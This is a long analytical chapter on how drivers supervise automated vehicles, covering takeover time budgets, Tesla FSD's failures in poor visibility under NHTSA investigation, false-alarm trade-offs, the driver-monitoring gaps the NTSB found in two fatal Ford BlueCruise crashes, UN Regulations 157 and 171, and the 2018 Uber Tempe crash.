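### Budgets that adapt to the driver

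Since takeover times vary so much, a fixed budget will be too short for some drivers and needlessly long for others. An adaptive system would predict how long the driver will take in the current traffic, add a buffer, and time its request accordingly. It has to make the prediction before it issues the request, using sensors in the wheel and pedals, information about surrounding traffic, and perhaps cameras that track the driver's eyes. It is unclear how ready the cameras are, because Liang and colleagues describe visual attention as a deployment-ready predictor in one passage and rate its validation as "emerging" in another.

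Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, tried to find the best buffer to add. Fifty-seven people sat in a driving simulator and played a memory game while the car drove itself along a two-lane motorway at 100 km/h. In the game, they pressed a button whenever a blue box returned to an earlier position. After 30 to 60 seconds, three beeps and a message on the windscreen told them to take over, with a collision on the road seven seconds ahead. They had to drive past it and then hand control back to the car. Each person did this nine times, with three levels of traffic and three levels of game difficulty, and after each takeover said how much more or less time they would have liked.

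Heavier traffic made drivers brake and steer more sharply, come closer to a collision, feel less safe and think they had less time. A harder memory game reduced the minimum time to collision and made drivers feel less safe, but it did not significantly change how hard they braked or steered. Across conditions, safety and comfort were best with buffers of about five to six seconds, and the buffer that drivers preferred stayed fairly stable.

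That last finding suggests that an adaptive system could predict the takeover time and add nearly the same buffer each time, but the experimenters did not set the buffers. Every request came seven seconds before the collision, so a driver had a buffer of five or six seconds only by responding within one or two seconds. Those drivers may have done well because they were quick and alert, in which case giving a slower driver the same buffer would not produce the same result. The stated preferences do not have this problem, although people may be poor judges of how much time they need.

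Li and others varied the buffer in an experiment, giving participants three, four, five or six seconds. The participants completed every takeover and liked four seconds best. This gives designers some reason to choose a buffer between four and six seconds, but not to treat any single value as settled.

Sensor range also limits adaptive budgets. A planned motorway exit is on the map, so the car can announce it as early as necessary. But for an obstacle that only the sensors can detect, the budget cannot exceed $R/v$, the sensor range divided by the car's speed. The car must then adapt to a slow or distracted driver mostly by driving more slowly. If the sensors reach 200 metres and the driver needs ten seconds, the car must travel no faster than 20 metres per second, or about 45 mph.

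### Why alerts come late or not at all

Even a long-range sensor cannot see through the vehicle in front. In Texas, the car ahead of the Ford swerved out of the lane moments before the crash. The second crash that the NTSB investigated happened a week later in Philadelphia. A Mach-E in the same hands-free mode was travelling at 72.4 mph through roadworks with a 45 mph limit when a Hyundai ahead of it swerved around two stationary cars. The Mach-E hit the stationary cars without any recorded braking or steering, and both of their drivers died.

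Such a driver has less time to react at higher speeds. If the stationary cars had come into view 100 metres ahead, the Ford's driver would have had 3.1 seconds before reaching them at 72.4 mph and 5.0 seconds at the 45 mph speed limit. The NTSB concluded that at the speed limit, the car's collision avoidance systems would have been more likely to warn the driver sooner or make the crash less severe.

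Silent failures are harder to handle, because the car has to detect that its own sensing has failed. A camera dazzled by a low sun still produces an image, and the software may find no vehicle in it. The result is the same as for an empty road unless the software separately estimates how reliable the image is. A second kind of sensor helps. If a radar detects an object where the camera shows nothing, the disagreement is a sign that one of them has failed.

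An alert about poor visibility also has to come before any obstacle appears. If fog limits the view to 100 metres, a driver at 74.7 mph is only three seconds away from an obstacle when it becomes visible. The driver needs the warning on entering the fog, when there is still time to slow down.

### Tesla's Full Self-Driving in poor visibility

US regulators are investigating this kind of failure in Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a Level 2 feature that relies on cameras alone to sense the road. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021. It then introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to detect when conditions such as glare, fog or dust have impaired the cameras and warn the driver.

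NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of Tesla's FSD, PE24031, in October 2024 after four reported crashes. When it closed that stage on 18 March 2026, it had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that in the crashes it reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In the additional crashes identified from Tesla's answers, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

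The fatal crash happened in November 2023. Tesla reported it to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it. Tesla also told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying all the relevant crashes, so NHTSA believes there may have been more.

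On the day it closed the preliminary evaluation, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, a more detailed inquiry that can lead to a recall. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from about 2.4 million. In its opening summary, NHTSA raises concerns about both Tesla's original detection system and its later update, and plans to examine six more recent incidents that may be related.

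Drivers using FSD are supposed to watch the road throughout, but those who know that the car warns them when its cameras are impaired may assume the cameras are working when there is no warning. That would be a fairly understandable omission error. In its 2 July letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening.

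The agency asked Tesla how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility after the condition comes into view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it switches off. It also asked why Tesla had changed the alert for degraded FSD in 2024 from a red message with a chime to a yellow one with no sound. A driver looking elsewhere could easily miss the newer version.

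NHTSA also questioned what Tesla had told its customers, including a post by Elon Musk that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". It asked for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of using cameras alone. Tesla said in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting", a new way of processing the camera signal, eliminates the performance loss caused by glare. NHTSA has asked for the test results and a list of the cars that have it.

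Tesla's answers to NHTSA's 24 requests were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for all or part of eight requests, including those on driver alerts and on changes meant to reduce false detections. The investigation was still under way in October, according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026).

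The nine crashes raise a serious concern, but calculating how often the detection system fails would also require knowing how many times FSD encountered similar glare or fog and warned its driver in time. NHTSA has asked for that count and for the number of false alarms.

### The false-alarm trade-off

Any system that looks for hazards can catch more of them by responding to weaker evidence, but it will then raise more false alarms. Real hazards are so rare that even an accurate system can produce mostly false ones. If $p$ is the share of checks in which there is a hazard, $d$ the share of hazards that the system detects, and $f$ the share of harmless situations in which it raises an alarm anyway, then the chance that a given alarm is real is

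$$\frac{p\,d}{p\,d+(1-p)\,f}.$$

Suppose a car checks for hazards once per second, and a hazard is present in one of every 100,000 checks. Suppose also that the system detects 99% of hazards and has a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. In 100,000 checks, it will raise about 100 false alarms and about one real one, so only about 1 alarm in 100 is real. The driver will hear a false alarm about every 17 minutes and a real one about once every 28 hours of driving.

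Better detection hardly helps, because a system that caught every hazard would still raise the same 100 false alarms. To make half the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the false-alarm rate a hundredfold, to 0.001%. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba made this argument about collision warnings in *Alarm effectiveness in driver-centred collision-warning systems* (1997), and concluded that designers must consider how rare collisions are as well as how sensitive the system is.

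False alarms matter because people learn from them. In laboratory work Bliss, Gilson and Deaton published in 1995, most participants' response rates roughly matched the probability that an alarm was real. Those alarms were far more reliable than 1 in 100, so the experiment doesn't show how drivers would treat the system in the example, but they probably wouldn't brake every time. Ignoring such alarms may even be sensible when responding has serious drawbacks, just as it can be sensible to check a reliable machine only rarely.

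The right threshold depends on what the system does when it detects something. Let $C_m$ be the cost of missing a hazard, $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm, and $q$ the probability, given what the sensors report, that the hazard is real. Responding is worthwhile if

$$q>\frac{C_f}{C_m+C_f}.$$

If missing a real hazard is 1,000 times as bad as a needless chime, the car should chime whenever the probability of a collision is above 0.1%. Needless hard braking on a highway is much worse than a needless chime, since the car behind may not stop in time. If a miss is only 50 times as bad as needless braking, the car should brake only when the probability reaches about 2%. This is a good reason to warn before braking. But the formula treats the harm of a false chime as fixed, even though frequent chimes make drivers less likely to respond to a real one.

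### Ford's choice about stationary vehicles

Ford faced this trade-off when it designed its cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles above 65 mph, for fear of false detections. (NHTSA, in its own investigation of the system, puts the threshold at 62 mph. Both fatal crashes happened above 70, so the difference does not affect them.)

Cruise control has to recognise obstacles at long distances because it is meant to brake gently. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, a car needs about 128 metres to stop from 62 mph and 186 metres from 74.7 mph. The faster the car, the further away the system has to distinguish a stationary vehicle in its lane from a sign beside it. Mistakes are also more dangerous at speed, because braking for a sign on a fast road surprises the drivers behind.

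Ford's reasoning is defensible for cruise control alone, when the driver is steering and presumably looking ahead. It is much harder to defend in a car that also steers itself and lets the driver take their hands off the wheel at those speeds. The design reduced needless braking by relying on the driver to brake when the system failed to, in a mode that makes drivers less likely to be watching the road.

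Automatic emergency braking, which acts later and brakes much harder, could in principle have compensated, but Ford did not expect it to react in such conditions either. The NTSB points out that a recently issued federal standard covers those conditions. Better sensors would ease the trade-off between misses and false alarms, because they distinguish vehicles from signs at longer range, reducing both. Until a car has such sensors, its designers can lower the maximum speed at which the hands-free mode works.

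### UN Regulation 157

A Level 3 car must handle stationary vehicles itself, because the driver is allowed to look away. UN Regulation 157 sets the rules for automated lane keeping at this level. Many countries in Europe and elsewhere apply it, but the United States does not. The regulation took effect in 2021 for speeds up to 60 km/h, and later amendments raised the limit to 130 km/h.

The regulation's term for a takeover request is a "transition demand". If a handover is foreseeable, for example because the car's approved stretch of motorway is ending, the car must make the demand early enough to stop safely before that point if nobody responds. If something unexpected happens, it must make the demand as soon as it detects the problem. It keeps driving while it waits for a response, and must make the demand more insistent within four seconds.

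If the driver still does not take over, the car begins a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which it switches on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 metres per second squared. It must wait at least ten seconds after the demand before it begins, unless the car or the system has a severe failure. At 130 km/h, a car that waits ten seconds and then brakes at that rate travels about 524 metres before it stops. A map can show the end of a motorway that far ahead, but sensors can rarely detect an obstacle at that distance.

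The regulation therefore requires the car to handle obstacles without relying on the driver to take over in time. The car must be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle in its lane at any speed the system operates at, and must brake or swerve in an emergency while the transition demand is still running. A driver who needs 25 seconds, or who never responds, should not cause a crash merely by being slow. This matches Bainbridge's rule for failures that unfold within seconds.

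A driver who grabs the wheel after nine seconds has met the takeover demand in time, but may still hit another car by changing lanes without looking. The system can also fail without alerting the driver. Manufacturers must have a strategy for detecting conditions that shorten the sensors' range, but Tesla had one too, and NHTSA is now investigating whether it works.

The minimal risk manoeuvre can also endanger other people. If a car stops in its lane on a fast road at night because its driver is asleep, the next car to approach may be a Level 2 car that does not brake for it.

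## Driver monitoring and what it misses

When a Level 2 car does not brake for a stopped vehicle, it depends on its driver to see the vehicle. Carmakers therefore fit driver monitoring systems, which use sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is attentive and issue alerts if not. In both of the fatal Ford crashes of 2024, the monitoring system classed the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before impact.

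### How a car infers attention

No sensor in a car measures attention directly. In an older method, a sensor detects the slight twisting force (torque) of a hand on the steering wheel, and the car warns the driver if the sensor detects none for some time. A driver can satisfy this system with one hand while watching a film, and a weight on the wheel may work too. In 2016, a Tesla using Autopilot hit a lorry near Williston, Florida, in the first fatal Level 2 crash that the NTSB investigated. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the sensor had detected torque for a total of 25 seconds.

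Cameras give more direct evidence. In the Ford Mach-E, a camera on top of the steering column films the driver's face, and software estimates where the head and eyes are pointing. The software then assigns the gaze to a zone, such as the windscreen, the centre screen, the instruments, a side window or the footwell. Only gaze at the windscreen counts as attentive. The estimate can be wrong by up to 4.1 degrees, which is about 2.6 inches at the lower edge of the windscreen zone.

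Ford's system then uses a timer to judge whether the driver is distracted, and it issues an alert when the driver has looked away from the road for five continuous seconds. If the driver is looking at the instruments, a message appears there first and a chime follows three seconds later. Otherwise, the message and chime come together. If the driver still does not look up, the car emits a continuous sound and vibrates, and finally brakes to about 6 mph, or to a complete stop if it cannot detect the lane lines.

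When BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 feature, requires hands on the wheel, it monitors the driver through both steering torque and a camera. It gives the first warning after 15 seconds without torque. In hands-free mode, the driver needs to apply torque only to switch the feature on, and after that only the camera monitors the driver.

Ford did not design the camera system to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. A separate drowsiness feature monitors the car's steering for irregularities, so it works only while the driver is steering.

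A driver's hand position shows how quickly they could act, and their gaze direction shows what they could have seen. Neither shows whether the driver understands that the car ahead is stationary and that the automation will not brake for it.

### The San Antonio crash

The Texas crash happened on a motorway in San Antonio. The Ford's driver, a 44-year-old man, had bought the car new and put nearly 12,000 miles on it. He was following directions on the centre screen to a charging station. The NTSB found no sign that he was drunk or tired.

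The car alerted the driver twice in the last half-minute, as the press reported. It displayed a message and sounded a chime 29 and 8 seconds before the impact, each time because he had been looking away for at least five seconds. It gave no alert in the last five seconds, when his gaze moved back and forth.

| Seconds before impact | Where the driver was looking |
|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Centre screen |
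| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Centre screen |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Centre screen |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road |

The driver looked at the road for a total of 1.0 second in the last 5 seconds before the crash, and never for more than 0.4 seconds at a time. (One passage of the NTSB's report gives 0.4 seconds as the total, but that figure matches only the longest single glance.) The monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

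The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds before impact. The recordings support a lower minimum. The look that triggered the alert 29 seconds before impact must have begun at least 34 seconds before impact, so most of it falls outside that period. The recorded time he spent looking away within the last 30 seconds totals 10 to 13 seconds, although the true total may be higher because the record of his gaze is incomplete.

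The stationary Honda was in plain view for much of this time. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view for 1,300 feet (about 400 metres), or about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. The car that changed lanes to avoid the Honda was, by its driver's account, at least five seconds ahead of the Ford, and the NTSB concluded that it had not blocked the Ford driver's view of the Honda. The Honda was therefore visible when the second alert sounded, about 267 metres ahead. To stop in time, the driver had to start braking hard 2.4 seconds before the impact, which left him 5.6 seconds after the alert to notice the Honda and react.

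The alert didn't escalate, as it would have if the driver had ignored it, so it got him to look up at least briefly. But he told police afterwards, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

### What a glance can reveal

A driver can see a car ahead without realising that it has stopped. At night on a quiet road, the main clue is looming, the growth of an object's image as it gets closer. If an object is $\tau$ seconds away at a steady closing speed, its image grows during a glance of $g$ seconds by a factor of about

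$$\frac{\tau}{\tau-g}.$$

A car ahead moving at the driver's own speed does not appear to grow. During a 0.2-second glance eight seconds before the impact, the Honda would have appeared to grow by only 2.6%, which a driver could easily miss. During a two-second look, it would have appeared to grow by a third. It appeared to grow by 12.5% during the driver's glance 3.6 seconds before the impact. It appeared to grow by a third during his next glance, but by then he could no longer have stopped.

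There may have been other clues. The NTSB thinks at least some of the Honda's rear or hazard lights were on, though neither the Ford's driver nor the driver who avoided the Honda remembered seeing any.

How much people take in from a glance also depends on what they expect. In a laboratory experiment that the NTSB cites, people recognised road hazards in video clips of less than half a second, but half of the clips contained a hazard. When Kosovicheva, Wolfe and Wolfe (2022) put hazards in only 1% of scenes, viewers missed 57% of them. A driver on an open motorway at ten in the evening expects stopped cars to be even rarer than that.

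Drivers who look away from the road also respond more slowly to hazards that appear after they look back. In a driving simulator, Horrey and Wickens introduced hazards just after drivers had returned their eyes to the road, leaving them about 2.5 seconds to avoid a collision. Drivers who had looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took 2 seconds on average to respond and crashed more often, while those who had looked inside for less than 1.1 seconds took 1.5 seconds and had no crashes. All of them were driving manually, so the results may understate the delay for someone who has left the driving to the car.

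### The five-second timer

The Ford's timer started again from zero whenever the system detected a look at the road of at least 0.2 seconds. (It required a longer look after an alert to a driver whose eyes were somewhere distant, such as the floor, but Ford describes those cases as unusual.) A driver who alternates $a$ seconds of looking away with $b$ seconds of looking at the road is therefore inattentive for a share

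$$\frac{a}{a+b}$$

of the time, and never gets an alert as long as $a$ stays below 5 and $b$ is at least 0.2.

A driver who alternates between looking at a screen for 1.6 seconds and at the road for 0.2 seconds spends 89% of the time looking away from the road. If each look at the screen lasts 4.9 seconds, the share is 96%, and at 74.7 mph the car travels about 164 metres during each look away. The San Antonio driver looked away for 80% of the last five seconds.

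His longest look at the screen in that time lasted 1.6 seconds, within the 2-second limit that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices recommend for a single look away. The danger came from the total time he spent looking away, which the system did not track because its timer reset at every glance. The NTSB concluded that a system with this kind of reset does not effectively mitigate visual distraction.

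A three-second limit alone would have helped a little, because the second alert would have come 10 to 13 seconds before the impact instead of 8. But the same brief glance could have cancelled that alert.

### The Philadelphia crash

In the Philadelphia crash, the camera recorded the driver's gaze on the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before impact, and the system rated her as attentive with high confidence. The 23-year-old had switched to hands-free mode less than 90 seconds before the crash. She received one alert for looking away, 26 seconds before impact, and three seconds later the system registered her eyes as back on the road.

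The system also saved a single image, taken two seconds before the crash. It shows her sitting upright with her eyes open and her forearms apparently resting on the wheel. Her left hand is at the top of the frame, holding a dark rectangular object that the NTSB believes was probably a phone.

Investigators tested whether the camera would have detected this. At a Ford facility in November 2024, they put a volunteer in the same position in a parked Mach-E and had him look at a series of targets while they read off the zone the system assigned.

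| Where the volunteer looked | Zone assigned by the system |
|---|---|
| Markers on the windscreen | Windscreen |
| Markers just below the windscreen | Instruments, with one exception |
| Top of the steering wheel, no phone | Instruments |
| Phone at the top of the wheel, upright or sideways | Windscreen |

(The exception was a marker that he had to move his head to see past the sideways phone. The system then switched between the two zones.)

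The camera faces the driver from the steering column, so it cannot see an object between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. It can only estimate gaze direction, which is almost the same whether the driver is looking at a phone held there or at the road beyond it. More precise eye tracking would not fully solve this. The car would have to detect the phone, or detect that the eyes are focused on something close.

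The test involved one volunteer, three inches taller than the driver, and it does not prove that the driver was looking at a phone. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and investigators could not examine the phone for other activity. The NTSB suggests that she was probably holding the phone at the top of the wheel to avoid alerts. That is plausible, since she had just received an alert, but the top of the wheel is also a comfortable place to hold a phone.

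Distraction was only part of the cause. The NTSB estimated from a hospital blood test that her blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, roughly twice the level at which Pennsylvania law presumes impairment. Cannabis may have worsened her impairment. Newsday reported that prosecutors had charged her with homicide while driving under the influence and that no trial date had been set.

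Her speeding also shortened the time in which the road allowed a clear view of the stopped cars, from 7.9 seconds at the 45 mph limit to about 5 seconds. The car ahead blocked that view for part of the time, but investigators could not establish for how long.

The automation did no better. Its combined radar and camera system first registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before the impact, with a confidence level of 0, when automatic braking required 5. The car requested a collision warning in the last 0.2 seconds, too late for anyone to react.

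Both people who died had stopped on the road, one because his car had broken down and the other to help him. One was standing beside the cars and the other was getting out of his.

### The NTSB's recommendations and Ford's reply

The NTSB attributed both crashes partly to the drivers' overreliance on the automation and concluded that both drivers had adequate opportunity to see the hazard and at least begin to avoid it. But it also criticised the car's design and made two recommendations to Ford for its new vehicles.

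Ford should change its monitoring system so that it warns drivers who repeatedly glance away, detects whether they are looking at the road or at an object held in front of it, and spaces its alerts to minimise the time they spend looking away. Ford should also prevent drivers from turning off automatic emergency braking while BlueCruise is engaged, and limit how far they can exceed the speed limit. Its optional speed assistance reads speed limit signs, but drivers can set it to allow 20 mph over the limit, so even with it on, the car in Philadelphia could have entered the 45 mph zone at 65 mph.

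The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require the same three improvements in driver monitoring on all new cars with Level 2 features. It asked the Department of Transportation, of which NHTSA is part, to issue guidelines that include maximum speeds based on what a car's safety systems can handle. It also repeated an earlier call for technology that detects drunk drivers. In 2021, Congress gave the department until November 2024 to require such technology, but it missed the deadline.

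Ford said that it would seriously consider the recommendations. In a CNN story on KVIA's website, a spokesperson noted that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". This is a narrow defence, because the NTSB's main criticism was that the monitoring system worked as Ford had designed it and that the design was inadequate. Even when it works correctly, a five-second timer that resets after 0.2 seconds lets a driver look away for most of a journey.

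Even the claim about equipment is open to some doubt. The San Antonio car had a module that should have saved camera images and data from the driving sensors, but it recorded nothing of the crash. Ford suggested a sudden loss of power, but police video shows the car's hazard lights flashing after the crash. The NTSB could not determine why the module recorded nothing.

Missing records make it hard to learn how often monitoring systems fail in this way. Ford heard about the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and about the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB. US rules require carmakers to report serious crashes involving Level 2 features, but only those they learn of. Tesla, whose cars send back crash data automatically, filed 2,439 reports between July 2021 and December 2025, about 85% of the total. Nine carmakers filed fewer than ten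 each. These counts depend more on how carmakers find out about crashes than on how safe their cars are. The NTSB therefore also called for requirements on crash data recording and automatic crash notification.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla made the best-known attempt to fix driver monitoring after cars were on the road. In December 2023, it recalled about 2 million cars in the United States (NHTSA recall 23V838) because Autopilot's controls might not do enough to prevent misuse. The remedy, a software update, made the alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

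NHTSA closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024. It had identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part. It concluded that Tesla's system for keeping drivers engaged was too weak for what Autopilot allowed them to do, and that the mismatch between drivers' expectations and Autopilot's capabilities had created a "critical safety gap".

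NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Updated cars had continued to crash, and the agency's preliminary tests of them had raised concerns. Parts of the remedy required the owner to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse some of it. These are good reasons to doubt the remedy, but they do not show how many crashes it prevented. Measuring that would require comparing crash rates per mile on Autopilot before and after the update, on similar roads.

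### Whether alerts and lockouts change behaviour

Alerts can keep a driver's eyes on the road without keeping the driver ready to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018), which the NTSB cites, reports a test-track experiment on this. In it, 76 people supervised a highly reliable car for about 30 minutes, with reminders to keep their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. The car then failed to respond to an obstacle in its path. The reminders had kept people looking ahead and holding the wheel, but 21 of them (28%) hit the obstacle while looking at it.

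Many of these drivers had apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle. Explicit instructions about the system's limits did not prevent such crashes either. A system that monitored hands and eyes perfectly would have classed these drivers as attentive, which in an ordinary sense they were.

Drivers also learn what the system requires. In *Finding Windows of Opportunity* (2025), Mueller, Gershon and colleagues followed drivers for a month as they used a Level 2 feature that monitors steering torque. The drivers received a first hands-off-wheel warning every 3.2 miles on average, and usually stopped it by nudging the wheel within a few seconds. Warnings escalated less and less often over the month, mainly because the drivers got better at answering the first one. They continued to look away and do other things.

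A fall in escalated alerts is poor evidence that a monitoring system is working. A fall in the time drivers spend looking away would be better evidence, and quicker responses when the automation fails would be better still.

Lockouts, which disable the feature for the rest of a trip or longer, give drivers a stronger incentive, but they usually apply only to drivers who ignore repeated or escalating alerts. All three alerts in the last 30 seconds before the Ford crashes were at the first stage that includes a chime, and both drivers looked up soon enough to prevent further escalation. A lockout for ignored alerts would not have affected either of them. A lockout that counted these early alerts might have affected the San Antonio driver, who received two within 21 seconds, but it would also lock out some careful drivers whom the camera had misread.

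How a car shares the driving may affect drivers' attention as much as its alerts do. The NTSB cites research in which drivers stayed more engaged when the car let them steer alongside it, although the car then kept to the centre of its lane less precisely. Shared steering works only if drivers keep their hands on the wheel. Another study found that drivers took up other activities considerably more with a newer system, which could steer for longer without interruption, than with an older one from the same manufacturer. Better automation can thus increase the demands on the monitoring system.

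Owners' beliefs also differ between brands. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, surveyed people who regularly used Level 2 features from three manufacturers. The share who were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52%, depending on the manufacturer. Owners who were more comfortable also reported doing more things other than driving. The survey can't show which came first, since people who want to use their phones may choose cars that make it easy.

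### What the standards require

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, sets requirements for driver monitoring that Ford's system could not fully meet in 2022. The table shows the NTSB's summary of the requirements for Euro NCAP's top ratings.

| | Ford Mach-E (2022) | Euro NCAP |
|---|---|---|
| One long look away | Alert after 5 seconds | Alert after 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Not counted | Detected at 10 seconds in total within 30 seconds |
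| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone held at the top of the wheel | Not detected | Must be detected |

Under these rules, a driver who alternates 1.6 seconds of looking away with 0.2 seconds of looking at the road would reach the limit after about 11 seconds. In the Ford, the same driver would never get an alert. The longer reset also makes the driver more likely to notice looming, because much more change is visible in two seconds than in 0.2 seconds.

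A determined driver could still exploit the rules. If a two-second look at the road clears the whole count, a driver could look away for almost ten seconds in short stretches, look ahead for two seconds and start again. They would be looking away nearly 80% of the time, but would still take one proper look at the road every 12 seconds or so. On a straight, empty motorway, that might be enough to spot a stationary car in time.

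Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but European law also requires monitoring. The EU has required gaze-based distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, whether the driver or a Level 2 feature is steering. UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024, sets rules for Level 2 features in many of the countries that apply Regulation 157. It requires the car to prompt the driver to look back at the road after at most five seconds of looking away, to escalate if the driver does not respond, and eventually to stop. Its limit for a single look away is the same as Ford's and less strict than Euro NCAP's.

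The IIHS concentrates on how easily drivers can defeat the system. Its testers check how accurately a car tracks the head and eyes, whether it detects a driver holding a phone-sized object, and whether a weight on the steering wheel defeats it. In its first ratings of Level 2 safeguards, published in March 2024, the IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems poor.

The United States has no mandatory standard for driver monitoring. In 2020, the NTSB asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop one together. In 2025, NHTSA told the NTSB that SAE International had shown little interest, but that NHTSA had enough expertise to develop a standard alone. NHTSA presented early research results that November but had not proposed a rule by March 2026.

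## Trained operators in test cars, cockpits, weapon crews and control rooms

Trained operators also sometimes fail to override automation in time. Most owners of Level 2 cars have no training in supervising automation, whereas an employer can select professionals, teach them the system's limits, rehearse emergencies and dismiss anyone who looks away. Yet the airline pilots who shut down a healthy engine in a simulator were professionals, and official investigations describe trained operators who failed outside the laboratory. These failures count against the idea that lack of training is the main problem. They did not always occur at the same step in overriding the machine, and training helps with some steps much more than with others.

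### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV with Uber's experimental self-driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing the system to drive mapped routes by itself, but until it could, a paid operator had to sit behind the wheel and watch the road, as a Level 2 driver must. Uber's procedures required the operator to keep her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake.

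The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which combines the car's data with video of the operator. Lidar sensors measure distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman and classes her as a vehicle | |
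| 5.2 | Lidar classes her as an unknown, stationary object | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between vehicle and unknown object | |
| 2.6 | Classes her as a bicycle | |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it | |
| 1.2 | Bicycle in the car's path; recognises an emergency and suppresses braking | |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | |
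| 0.02 | | Turns the wheel |
| 0 | Hits the woman at 39 mph | |
| 0.7 after | | Brakes |

The car tracked the woman for 5.6 seconds without classifying her as a pedestrian. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore treated someone walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, which it predicted would stay still or travel along the next lane. The software also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

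Uber's engineers defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, or a very rapid increase in braking. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres, much as Ford feared needless braking for signs and bridges. But the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the car could no longer avoid the collision when the delay ended, it sounded an alert and slowed gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to reduce the impact.

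An alert at the start of that second would probably also have come too late. In Gold and colleagues' simulator experiment, people already driving by hand took 1.23 seconds on average to respond to a crash ahead, and the Tempe operator would have had 1.2 seconds.

If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as it recognised the emergency, it would have hit the woman at roughly 17 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so removing the one-second delay alone would have achieved little, because the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

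The Volvo's factory-fitted safety systems might have prevented the crash, but Uber had set them to switch off whenever its own system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar could interfere. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed that the sensors worked ideally, the standard car would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. It avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three.

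An attentive operator would probably have had enough time to brake. The NTSB estimates that she would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react, depending on whether she noticed the woman as the car left a curve or as soon as the radar detected her. This is probably a slight underestimate, because the calculation seems to subtract the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, and a braking car covers only half the distance in that time that it would at full speed. Based on the recorded distances, she would have had about 2.6 to 4.3 seconds before she had to brake hard.

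The operator had completed Uber's three-week course, which included exercises on a closed track with motorised dummies that simulated jaywalking pedestrians. She had since completed the same route 73 times with the automation on. Uber had never disciplined her and had rewarded her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and the operator spent 34% of that time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her longest look down lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road. Her account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's records show no interaction.

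The NTSB describes this prolonged distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It was also a deliberate breach of Uber's ban on phones, which other operators had broken too. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 of them, retraining nine and dismissing nine. The true number was probably higher, because Uber rarely checked the video from inside the cars unless someone had reported a possible violation.

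Until the autumn of 2017, Uber's test cars also carried a second operator, who sat in the passenger seat and recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave that job to the driver, with a simpler tablet, which let it run more cars with the same staff. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. Skitka's pairs of students made about as many errors as students working alone, so a second operator might not have spotted the pedestrian any sooner, but having a colleague in the next seat would have made it much harder for the driver to watch television.

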